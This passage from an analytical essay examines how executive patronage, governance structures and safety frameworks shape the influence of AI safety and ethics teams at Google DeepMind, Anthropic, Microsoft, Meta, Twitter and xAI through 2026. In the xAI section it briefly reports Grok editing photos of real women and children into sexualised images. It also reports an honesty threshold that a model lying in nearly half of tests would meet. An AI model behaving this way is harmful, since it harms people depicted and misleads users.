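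Legg has been at DeepMind throughout the team's history, so there is no period without him that would help separate the effect of his support from the other explanations. His rank is the most likely reason that DeepMind had such a team years before most companies saw a use for one. The framework better explains why the testing has spread. But the Ethical AI team also looked secure until it angered senior executives, and DeepMind's team has not yet faced a conflict like that. It may face one soon, because it now works more closely with the Gemini teams, and a safeguard that slows a product is more likely to cause an argument than a paper about future AI.

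### The Gemini 2.5 Pro documents

Google let the public use Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 before publishing a safety report on it. According to *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025), this appeared to break promises Google had made to the US government and at international summits. The company published a six-page model card on 16 April. Google called the suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate", Fortune reported.

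The disagreement was partly about what counts as a release. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) promised a full technical report only once the 2.5 series was generally available, and Google still called the model a preview. Critics considered it released once people could use it. The critics had the stronger argument, because the label makes no difference to someone the model might harm.

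Critics also found the model card too thin. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser, called it "meager". The policy researcher Peter Wildeford complained that it came too late and contained too little for anyone to verify Google's safety promises, according to Dataconomy (2025). Thomas Woodside pointed out that Google's last report on dangerous capability tests dated from June 2024. A longer report appeared in late June 2025, but in August British lawmakers still accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust, according to Fortune (2025).

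Google has since been more punctual with its model cards. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists the Gemini 3 Pro card as last updated on 18 November 2025, the day Google launched the model, so the card was out by launch. Google also published a report on how it had assessed Gemini 3 Pro under the Frontier Safety Framework.

Hassabis and Legg held the same jobs in March and November 2025, so a change of patron can't account for the improvement. Having them in those jobs was not enough to get the model card out on time in March. Public criticism probably helped, and Google's own plan for regular reports may have too. The episode is weaker evidence about the safety team's influence over the launch itself, because Google can test a model thoroughly and still be slow to publish the results.

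### Hassabis steps back

On 5 August 2026 Google announced that Hassabis was giving up the day-to-day running of DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, took over and now reports to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive (Pichai and Hassabis, in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*). A Google spokesperson told Reuters that Kavukcuoglu has the final say on major decisions at DeepMind. Dean left the company at the same time.

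A few weeks later, Google prepared to move about 90 people who worked on AI responsibility from DeepMind to its global affairs division, which handles lobbying and public policy. Their work included testing models for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers and studying the psychological effects of chatbots. Some feared that they would lose independence and see less of what Gemini's developers were doing. Some asked to transfer to research teams staying in DeepMind, but Google refused, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. The company responded that bringing its responsibility teams together would help them better inform the safety of its models.

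Two years earlier, in April 2024, Google had made nearly the opposite argument when it moved responsible AI teams from Google Research into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled" (Google's *Building for our AI future*). Either arrangement can be defended, but the reversal shows how easily executives can change a team's access to information when no rule protects that access.

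Google's earlier Responsible Innovation team was also a discouraging precedent. In 2022 Google placed the team in the compliance unit of global affairs, and some members feared they would end up protecting Google more than its users. *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* reports that Google later divided the team.

The timing doesn't fit well with the view that Hassabis's exit caused the 2026 move. *Exclusive-Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, 2026) reports that Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu together told staff on 6 August that several nontechnical teams would leave DeepMind. Hassabis had also handed the management of Gemini to deputies soon after starting the project in 2023. The change of leader and the transfer of teams look like parts of the same effort to bring DeepMind under closer corporate control. No known report lists Legg's team among those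 that moved.

Cai also writes that Google co-founder Sergey Brin, who no longer holds an executive title, has used his standing to push resources towards AI self-improvement. Legg's support for safety research therefore competes with other powerful people's support for faster progress. DeepMind's safety team could lose influence even if Legg stayed and supported it as strongly as before.

### The two teams on the five channels

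| Channel | Ethical AI, 2020 to 2021 | DeepMind's AGI safety team |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Google planned to double its AI ethics staff after the leaders had gone | Rapid growth in 2023 and 2024; no shortage of computing power reported in 2025 |
| Reporting line | Through Bengio until February 2021, then through Croak to Dean | Led by Shah within DeepMind; Legg named as sponsor in 2024 and 2025 |
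| Say over release | None on record | Risk assessments and advice; no known veto |
| Access to information | Mitchell locked out for five weeks before her dismissal | Access to frontier models and to details of how Google made them |
| Protection from dismissal | None on record; both leaders lost their jobs | No special protection on record |

Google's Ethical AI team had no known say over products, so it influenced how Google and other companies built language models mainly by publishing. Whoever controlled its papers therefore controlled much of its influence. Besides publishing, DeepMind's team has influence through the Frontier Safety Framework, which gives other parts of Google a reason to ask for the team's results before a launch.

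## Anthropic

At Anthropic, the safety researchers' patrons founded the company and still run it, whereas safety researchers at OpenAI and Google had to find a patron among leaders with other priorities. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, was OpenAI's vice-president of research until late 2020, when he and several colleagues left, partly because they disagreed with its leaders about safety. They started Anthropic the next year, and Jan Leike joined them from OpenAI in 2024. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that when the company's shares began trading in November 2026, Amodei told the audience at the Nasdaq that "an obsession with safety" had been part of Anthropic from the start.

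All seven of Anthropic's co-founders still share control of the company, so its safety teams have not lost a patron at the top. Its record shows what leaders who favour safety work do with their power, but not what the staff would achieve under other leaders. For now, the company's safety work would look much the same whether its rules were excellent or useless.

### The trust that elects the board

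Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' returns against its stated purpose and the interests of the people it affects. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before selling shares to the public, breaks down the votes by class of share.

| Class | Who holds it | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| A | Mainly public investors | One vote per share on general matters |
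| N | Mainly business partners | Almost nothing |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the directors the trust doesn't elect |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of most directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, can appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, but the founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" (*As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026).

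Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs the trust. The first five trustees in 2023 included one alignment researcher, Paul Christiano. He left in 2024 and now sits on OpenAI's safety committee. Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist, joined in 2025. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees without technical training can still choose good directors, but they would depend more on management to tell them when a model is dangerous.

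For several months in 2026, the trust didn't have a majority on the board. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, loops (2026) explained that Jay Kreps, one of the trust's four directors, resigned in May and that his seat was still empty on 7 October. That left three directors elected by the trust and three by shareholders, two of whom were Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. As chief executive, Amodei had the tie-breaking vote, so he would have won if the board had split along those lines over a launch. The trust could have prevented this by filling the seat, and leaving it open suggests that the trustees didn't expect a dispute.

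It is harder to tell how easily the trust could lose its powers. Anthropic disclosed in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, but it didn't disclose how large. The trust agreement was still unpublished in early October 2026. As loops read the company's charter at that time, nobody could convert the trust's special share into ordinary stock without the trust's consent. Mowshowitz read the October filing as letting the founders and employees overrule the trust if they act together.

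If that reading is right, the employees are an important check on the founders, though they might not be a strong one, since OpenAI's staff sided with Altman against the board in 2023. Anthropic's employees might side with the trust if they thought the founders had abandoned the company's purpose, but a dispute over delaying a profitable model would put their own money at risk.

### Who decides on a release

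The trust's influence over a particular model is indirect. Theo Francis of the Wall Street Journal reported that it could block important company decisions under undisclosed rules, in an article Bilanz published in translation as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). Anthropic also has to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. But Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out that, according to the filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They choose directors and give advice, the directors supervise the executives, and the executives decide how to train and release Anthropic's Claude models.

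The board's role in a launch is also unclear. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing in the prospectus that explicitly requires management to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Unlike OpenAI's committee, this one has no publicly known power to halt a release.

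The most specific rules come from the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's safety framework. It created a Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive in charge of making the policy work. Under the second version, from October 2024, the officer:

- approved decisions to train or deploy models, based on reports about their abilities and safeguards
- checked that the safety work had enough resources
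- interpreted the policy in unclear cases and proposed changes to the board
- received reports of breaches and had to tell the board promptly about any that posed a material risk of catastrophe.

The officer and the chief executive made the final decision on a release together. Before going ahead, they had to share the decision and the evidence with the board and the trust. The directors could then object, but the launch didn't need their approval.

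The first two holders of the job were Sam McCandlish and, from October 2024, Jared Kaplan. Both are co-founders with a share in the founders' voting company, and both held senior technical posts while serving as officer. A founder is much harder to ignore or dismiss than an ordinary compliance manager, so they probably had more authority than the written duties gave them. But they were also responsible for building the models they assessed, and a second line of defense is meant to keep those roles separate. If a hired manager took over from a founder, the officer's influence could shrink considerably even if the written duties stayed the same.

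Staff could report breaches of the policy to the officer anonymously. In the 2024 version, Anthropic also promised to ban retaliation and to let staff take complaints about the officer directly to board members. That route matters because the officer helped approve launches, so a complaint about a rushed launch could easily be a complaint about the officer.

Anthropic also promised in the policy not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people raising safety concerns. Critics had recently drawn attention to such terms in some of its severance agreements, and in July 2024 McCandlish wrote that the company was removing them and wouldn't enforce the old ones against anyone who raised safety concerns. The critics were outsiders, so the episode is better evidence that Anthropic responds to embarrassment than that its internal channels work.

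### The Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023

The original policy set up AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the levels of precaution in biology laboratories. A model with more dangerous abilities needed stronger safeguards, and Anthropic promised to pause training if it couldn't provide them in time. Any change to the policy needed approval from the board, which had to consult the trust first. The table shows the main changes.

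| Version | Tightened or added | Loosened or dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Safety levels; a promise to pause if safeguards fell behind; tests at least every three months | |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Detailed duties for the officer; written reports on abilities and safeguards; protection for staff who report breaches | Interval between tests extended to six months |
| 2.2, May 2025 | | Third-level security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model |
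| 3.0, February 2026 | Regular public risk reports, with outside review in some cases; a published roadmap of safety goals | The unilateral promise to pause |

The early versions affected what Anthropic released and how. In May 2025 the company applied its third level of safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it couldn't rule out that the model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic hadn't established that the model had crossed the threshold, so the safeguards were a precaution, like those OpenAI applied to ChatGPT agent two months later. Anthropic also disclosed minor breaches, including a set of tests it finished three days late.

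But Anthropic had relaxed the security requirement for that level about a week before the launch. Critics objected to the timing and noted that Anthropic had also dropped an earlier promise to define the fourth level's tests before reaching the third. Protecting a model from the company's own engineers is difficult, and the revised standard may have been more realistic. Still, it is a bad sign when the people bound by a rule can rewrite it once it becomes inconvenient, even with a board's approval.

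The 2026 revision went much further. Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and moved the most demanding safeguards to the second list. It argued that one company might be unable to provide some of them, such as protection against the most capable state hackers, without government help, and that a careful developer that stopped alone would leave the lead to less careful ones. Kaplan told TIME that stopping wouldn't help anyone. The company kept a narrower commitment to delay development if its leaders believed both that Anthropic was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

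Chris Painter of the evaluator METR told TIME that he understood the change but thought it was a bad sign for the world's ability to handle these risks. He also worried that, without fixed thresholds, danger could increase gradually and never set off an alarm. Another problem is that the new promise depends on how Anthropic's leaders judge the race and the risk. The old one was useful because it would bind the company when they were tempted to continue.

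The February 2026 revision changed Anthropic's rules, but the executives who backed its safety staff stayed. If the staff's influence had come mainly from the promise to pause, it should have declined after the revision, but there is little sign that it did. Anthropic kept publishing risk reports, including a redacted one in August, which Amodei (2026) cited in *We Must Pace the Frontier* when he called for slower progress across the industry. In November the company delayed a training run, although it was no longer unconditionally committed to doing so.

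### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares started trading, Amodei (2026) announced three restrictions in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous collection of text and other data. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. CNN's report, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), focused on this pause. Finally, Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making future models more capable.

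Amodei described the steps as "voluntary and unilateral" and hoped to formalise them over time. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces his paragraph about the delay, in which he wrote that Anthropic had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". He said no incident had prompted the decision. The paragraph doesn't mention the Responsible Scaling Policy or its officer, or identify who made the decision. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei could extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with progress by January.

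Only a month earlier, Mowshowitz had read the company's filing to mean that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators on its premises but would otherwise slow down only if the whole industry did. Anthropic then took several steps alone, with no known change to its rules. Its leaders used their discretion in favour of safety, and they could reverse those decisions just as quickly. Amodei's essay contains a larger promise that also depends on their discretion. He thinks it is possible to build AI safely, but wrote that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Nobody outside the company's leadership has a known right to decide when that condition is met.

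The clearest gain for safety staff was in resources. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees from model-building teams to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Few safety teams have gained so many people at once. The first group moved "indefinitely" rather than permanently, and Anthropic's executives decide when the reassignment ends.

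The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5 to 7% of the nominal delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, explained that Anthropic was delaying one training run without stopping its research. Its staff could keep looking for better methods and use existing models to help, so they would recover most of the lost time later. Lifland thought the group's model slightly understated the delay's effect.

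The same group expected more from the 14-day wait. If Anthropic kept it up while AI took over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimated that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. It used the AI Futures Project's model too, so its result isn't independent support. Such a wait has a limited effect because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

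Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thought the offer hopelessly small because, even if superintelligence were still six generations of Claude away, six waits of 14 days would add up to only 84 days. Lifland, though, saw some value in practising the technique before anyone needs a longer wait. Amodei recommended legally requiring all frontier companies to wait 60 to 90 days.

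These estimates measure only time, and Amodei's main reason for the delay was to make the model harder to steal and better aligned. If six weeks of work by the enlarged teams prevented a theft, it would have been worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrived no later. Outsiders would struggle to verify either benefit. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Evaluators working inside the company could check that, and Anthropic had begun admitting some after Amodei's September essay.

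The announcement also didn't test whether Anthropic would put safety ahead of its shareholders, because the share price rose about 7% when the market opened. Investors may have thought that a six-week delay would cost little, or that it would reduce the risk of an expensive accident. A long delay while a rival was taking Anthropic's customers would be much better evidence of the founders' priorities.

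### Departures and dissent

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned in February 2026, about two weeks before the company dropped its promise to pause. In an open letter, he wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", in himself and in the organisation. He wrote warmly about his colleagues and didn't accuse Anthropic of breaking a particular rule. The letter shows that the head of a safety team felt commercial or competitive pressure even under sympathetic leaders, but it doesn't show which decisions that pressure changed.

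Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September. He had worked on pretraining at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and warned that self-improving AI could become uncontrollable as soon as the following year, according to The Business Index's *Why an Anthropic Researcher's Exit Could Rattle AI's $2 Trillion Bet* (2026). Coxon helped build the models, so his resignation isn't evidence that a safety team had lost influence. On the day of the stock-market debut, he spoke outside Anthropic's headquarters to more than 100 protesters who wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors.

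Mowshowitz objected to the company's strategy. He read Anthropic's filing as making recursive self-improvement the core of its business plan and warning that the company would lose to its rivals without it. Amodei distinguishes between using AI to help with research, which Anthropic has done for years, and letting models build their successors with no human involvement, which he considers dangerous. That distinction didn't satisfy the critics. Nolan reported that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months. Days before the debut, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

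The founders can therefore be generous patrons of safety research and still oppose some of the people who care most about safety. A safety team that relies on them has the most influence over how Anthropic takes part in the AI race and the least over whether it takes part. In the model's terms, β is probably high when the team wants more staff or a stricter test, and much lower when someone argues that Anthropic should stop building the next model.

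Employees who stay have also spoken publicly about the pace. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies in July, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research. Two months later, Amodei made a similar case in an essay with nearly the same title. The staff may have influenced him, or he may have agreed with them already. Either way, an executive could easily accept this kind of dissent, because the signatories asked governments to act and didn't criticise any one company.

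Sharma and Coxon both chose to leave, so neither case shows what happens to someone at Anthropic who objects to a launch and wants to keep the job. Few people outside the company would know if the anonymous reporting channel had ever changed a decision. One former employee told The Verge anonymously that the trust had no "meaningful power", a remark repeated in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (Tangermann, 2026). One anonymous opinion is weak evidence about a legal structure, but it suggests that at least one member of staff would not have thought to turn to the trustees.

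| Channel | Safety staff at Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Resources | Dozens of technical staff moved to safety work in 2026, and more than 100 others on the way |
| Reporting line | Ends with the founders; the first two Responsible Scaling Officers were founders themselves |
| Say over release | Under the 2024 policy, the chief executive and the officer decided, then informed the board and the trust |
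| Access to information | Written reports on models' abilities and safeguards, later joined by public risk reports |
| Protection from dismissal | Anonymous reporting and a promised ban on retaliation since 2024; no publicly known test |

### When the founders leave

Anthropic has planned for a patron's departure in unusual detail. The founders vote their special share as a group, so control would survive the loss of any one of them, even Amodei. If most of the remaining founders can't agree on how to vote, the share generally follows the votes of the ordinary Class A shareholders. Once most of the founders have left, the special share disappears and the board divides into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to KSL. A hostile investor would then need several years to replace the directors elected by shareholders, and the trust would still choose most of the board.

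These provisions protect the company's purpose better than they protect its safety staff. The trustees would choose most of the directors, and the directors would choose the chief executive, who would decide how many people work on alignment and how seriously to take their advice. A new chief executive could gradually cut the safety teams without breaching the company's charter, and the directors might not notice if the Responsible Scaling Officer depended on that chief executive for the job.

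The board majority appointed by the trust could dismiss a chief executive who went too far. OpenAI's directors also had that power, and lost their seats after using it. Anthropic's trustees would be in a stronger legal position, because the board can't remove them and they could replace directors who gave in. They would still need enough staff to stay and work for the new chief executive.

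## Ethics teams at Microsoft, Meta, Twitter and xAI

Anthropic's safety staff have always had the backing of its founders. Ethics teams at older technology companies had less secure support, and between September 2022 and November 2023 Microsoft, Meta and Twitter all closed, cut or dispersed some of theirs. These teams mostly worked on fairness, privacy and social harm in products that were already out or close to launch. xAI, which has the same owner as Twitter, builds frontier models and has had only a handful of safety staff.

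### Two teams at Microsoft

Under chief executive Satya Nadella, Microsoft had two groups working on responsible AI and kept only one, the Office of Responsible AI, which writes rules for the whole company. The other, the Ethics and Society team, belonged to the company's AI organisation and helped designers apply Microsoft's AI principles to particular products.

Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* reports that the Ethics and Society team had about 30 members in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. The team created a role-playing game in which designers imagined the harm a product might do. A former employee said colleagues would read the office's principles and not know how they applied, so the team showed them how to apply them and wrote rules where none existed.

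In 2022 the team examined Bing Image Creator, which uses an OpenAI model to generate pictures from text. Testers found that prompts naming only an artist and a medium, such as painting, could produce images almost indistinguishable from the artist's own work. The team suggested blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace for their work. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before launching the tool in several countries. Microsoft replied that it had modified the tool before launch to address the team's concerns. In either case, the team could identify problems early and describe them in detail, but others decided how to respond.

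In October 2022, the month of that launch, Microsoft cut the team to about seven people and transferred most of the others elsewhere in the company. Platformer obtained a recording of the meeting in which John Montgomery, a corporate vice-president for AI, explained why. He told the team that the pressure from Nadella and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, to get OpenAI's newest models to customers fast was "very very high". When an employee asked him to reconsider, he refused because "the pressures remain the same". He assured the staff that the team was "evolving" and not going away, since product teams would take on more of its work. On 6 March 2023, the remaining members learned on a video call that Microsoft was eliminating the team.

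Outsiders rarely hear what a manager privately tells the people affected by such a decision. Montgomery was describing second-hand what Scott and Nadella wanted, and a manager delivering bad news has some reason to blame his superiors. But the commercial stakes make his account believable. Microsoft had invested $11 billion in OpenAI and told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year.

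The final cut came during a round of 10,000 layoffs across Microsoft. Those layoffs can't explain the larger loss five months earlier, when Microsoft moved most of the team elsewhere. A patron leaving can't explain it either, because Scott and Nadella both stayed. In Aghion and Tirole's model, β (how well the boss's preferences suit the team) can fall without anyone leaving, and a sudden chance to overtake Google seems to have lowered it.

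### Why the rule-writing office survived

Natasha Crampton has led Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI since 2019, according to ITU's *Natasha Crampton*. The office's clearest patron is Brad Smith, the company's president. In a June 2021 memo, Smith (2021) moved Microsoft's responsible AI teams into a privacy and regulatory group under Julie Brill, within the legal department he ran. He expected "an era of rapidly expanding global technology regulation" and wanted Microsoft to be ready to comply with new laws on the day they took effect.

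That gave the office two kinds of support. Smith was powerful and interested in its work, and the company would need someone to do that work even if he left. In its memo on artists, the Ethics and Society team warned of damage to Microsoft's brand, but executives can accept that risk much more easily than they can ignore a law. Smith is still president, so it isn't possible to tell how much the office's survival depends on him.

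Scott was one of the two people whose demand for speed helped end the Ethics and Society team, but he was also a sponsor of Microsoft's AI rules. He and Smith lead the Responsible AI Council, a group of senior executives that oversees the company's whole responsible AI programme. In May 2023, two months after the team closed, Crampton announced that Microsoft would hire more responsible AI staff, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Ramping Up Its 'Responsible AI Program'* (2023). The company's leaders apparently wanted the work done, but in a form that fitted their launch schedule.

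Microsoft has described the office's reporting line in different ways. Its web page about internal projects, *Responsible AI*, states that the office "reports into" the board of directors. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* describes a looser arrangement in which the council holds quarterly oversight meetings and responsible AI leaders "regularly engage" with a board committee. Smith's 2021 memo placed the teams two levels below him. Most likely, the office answers to executives and briefs the board. If it reported to the board, its staff could take a complaint about Smith or Scott to someone senior to both executives.

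The office also oversees reviews of what Microsoft calls sensitive uses, such as systems that could affect someone's access to healthcare, cause serious injury or restrict human rights. Microsoft counted more than 450 of these reviews between July 2025 and June 2026, about a quarter of all the cases submitted since 2019. It also reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release that year, or almost 50 a week, so many of the reviews must be fairly quick. The figures are good evidence that the procedure has become routine, but a count of launches that reviewers delayed or changed would be better evidence of their influence.

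| | Ethics and Society | Office of Responsible AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Help designers apply the principles to products | Write company rules and oversee sensitive uses |
| Patron | None publicly known | Brad Smith, with Kevin Scott as co-leader of the council |
| Resources | About 30 people in 2020, seven in October 2022, none after March 2023 | Microsoft promised more responsible AI staff in May 2023 |
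| Reporting line | Within the AI organisation | Within the legal department in 2021; contact with a board committee |
| Say over release | Advice | Guidance and reviews before release |
| Access to information | Tested at least some products before launch | Sees products that meet the criteria for review |
| Protection from dismissal | None on record | A company whistleblower policy that now covers AI concerns |

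Montgomery's promise that product teams would take over the work was at least partly sincere. Microsoft now has "responsible AI champions" in its product groups. But a champion who works for a product manager may find it harder to object to a launch than a designer on a separate team did.

### Meta's two dispersals

Meta's Responsible Innovation team had about two dozen engineers, ethicists and other staff who looked for possible harms in new features for Facebook and Instagram. In September 2022 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had disbanded the team. A spokesman said the company remained committed to the team's goals and that most members would continue similar work elsewhere in the company, although Meta did not guarantee them new jobs.

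The Responsible AI team lasted about a year longer, and its origins fit the patronage explanation well. Mike Schroepfer, then chief technology officer, asked Joaquin Quiñonero Candela to start the work after the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal of 2018, according to a 2021 investigation by MIT Technology Review. Quiñonero Candela later led Preparedness at OpenAI. The investigation found that the team concentrated on bias in algorithms and did little about misinformation and polarisation, where remedies were more likely to reduce the time people spent on Facebook. So even with a senior patron, the team had limited influence on the company's most profitable decisions.

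By the end of 2022, Schroepfer and Quiñonero Candela had left those jobs. Meta had also broken up its central AI organisation that June and moved Responsible AI into a group working on social impact. In November 2023 it split up the team, sending most members to its generative AI product group and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said this would bring them closer to the development of its main products and that they would still support responsible AI work across the company.

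The team outlasted its founding patron by more than a year, so his exit doesn't explain the dispersal well. The timing fits better with Meta's rush into generative AI after ChatGPT's success. Some safety work on those models clearly continued, since a month after the dispersal Meta released Llama Guard, a model that screens chatbot conversations for harmful content. Llama Guard had an obvious commercial purpose because it helped developers use Meta's models, while there was less demand for work on whether Facebook's older algorithms treated people fairly.

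Mark Zuckerberg controlled most of Meta's shareholder votes throughout, so neither team could appeal to anyone above him. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on posts, had no say over staffing.

### Twitter changes owner

Twitter hired Rumman Chowdhury in early 2021 to lead a team on machine-learning ethics, transparency and accountability. The team had fewer than 20 people and was unusually willing to publish Twitter's faults. In 2021 its researchers confirmed that Twitter's automatic photo cropping slightly favoured white people over black people and women over men, and the company largely stopped using it. They also helped show that Twitter's recommendation algorithm amplified right-leaning politicians more than left-leaning ones in six of the seven countries studied. The team had no known power to veto products, though its findings could lead Twitter to change them.

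Elon Musk completed his purchase of Twitter on 27 October 2022 and immediately fired the chief executive, Parag Agrawal, and other senior leaders. On 4 November he laid off about half of the company's roughly 7,500 employees, including Chowdhury and all but one member of the ethics team.

The cuts to Chowdhury's team at Twitter are better evidence for patronage than most resignations, because a resignation may have the same cause as the team's decline. Musk didn't buy Twitter because of anything the team had done, and he didn't remove the old leadership over a quarrel about AI ethics. The team had the same staff, task and published record on 3 November as on 26 October. It lost nearly everyone eight days after Twitter's leaders were removed, so few other causes had time to develop.

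The mass layoffs make it harder to tell whether the team was cut because it lacked executive support. Musk said he had no choice because the company was losing more than $4 million a day, and the purchase had also left Twitter with heavy debt. A new owner who admired the team might still have cut it to save money. Musk may never have considered the team individually, since managers had only days to draw up the layoff lists.

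An average cut at Twitter would have left the ethics team with about half its staff. Yoel Roth, then the head of trust and safety, said his department had lost about 15%, so the new leadership did distinguish between teams and protected some that dealt with harm. But it also eliminated the human rights team and most of the communications staff. This suggests that Musk's managers saw small groups without an operational role as expendable, but it does not show that they objected to AI ethics. Whatever their reason, no rule prevented them from cutting the team once the leaders who valued it had left.

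### xAI under the same owner

Musk founded xAI in 2023, so he could decide from the start how many safety staff it would have. By its own count, it had only four in summer 2025. xAI also absorbed Twitter, by then called X, and became part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX in early 2026.

CNN reported in January 2026 that three xAI safety staff had recently announced they were leaving. Vincent Stark had been head of product safety, Norman Mu had led safety work on post-training and reasoning, and Alex Chen had led work on the model's personality and behaviour. None gave a reason in public. They left around the time the company's chatbot, Grok, was causing an international scandal by editing photographs of real women and children into sexualised images. One of CNN's sources said Musk had been unhappy about restrictions on Grok's image generator.

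If that source was right, the company's most powerful person was working against the safety staff, and no one else at xAI could have made up for that. The departures would then show what happens to a team that never had a patron at the top, a situation the patron-exit test can't detect. But three people leaving a fast-growing company within weeks could also have had separate reasons, and many engineers and several co-founders left xAI around the same time. Musk has argued that safety is everyone's job there and doesn't need a separate department. Microsoft and Meta made a milder version of that argument when they broke up their teams.

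xAI's written framework seems to give safety work a more formal basis. In the August 2025 version, the company set numerical conditions for releasing a model, including that it should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about subjects such as biological and chemical weapons, and that it should be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. xAI also planned to name a "risk owner" for each main type of danger, and noted that employees could report concerns about imminent threats to government agencies.

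A numerical limit is harder to dispute than an executive's judgement, and staff can cite it whoever is in charge. But a limit constrains a company only if it is strict, and a model that lied in 49% of cases would meet xAI's honesty condition. The framework also dealt mainly with catastrophic misuse and loss of control, so it would have been little help to product safety staff in an argument about sexualised images.

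| Channel | Meta's Responsible AI team | Twitter's ethics team | xAI's safety staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Staff split between product and infrastructure groups in 2023 | Fewer than 20 people, then one | Four people in summer 2025 |
| Reporting line | Central AI organisation, then a social impact group | Unclear | Unclear |
| Say over release | No known veto | No known veto, but its research helped change a product | Numerical conditions in the framework |
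| Access to information | Unclear | Enough to study and publish on Twitter's own algorithms | Unclear |
| Protection from dismissal | None on record | None on record; almost all lost their jobs | A route to government agencies for imminent threats |

### What ethics staff told researchers

News coverage focuses on the teams that companies close, so broader studies of ethics staff are a useful check. In *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organisations in late 2019. They recruited some participants through others, and 21 of the 26 worked in the United States. More than half had no team, and 11 did the work in time they volunteered. Chowdhury, then at the consultancy Accenture, co-wrote the study.

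Ali and colleagues added about 40 hours of observation at talks and industry events to their 25 interviews. Four of the interviews were with machine-learning workers who did not specialise in ethics, to learn how others in the industry saw the ethics staff. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, by Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), is the broadest source, reviewing 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. Of these, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so the literature is much better at describing how staff see their position than at measuring what changes it.

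The three sources largely agree about leadership support. Several people told Rakova and colleagues that their concerns were heard because they were senior, and whether staff could resolve a dispute often depended on whom they knew and trusted. Ayesha, a doctoral student who had worked at several technology companies, told Ali and colleagues that leaders must have given her team some support or it would not have existed. But the team had too little staff time and lacked the authority to require changes before a launch. An executive can therefore help a team get started but do little to help it at a deadline.

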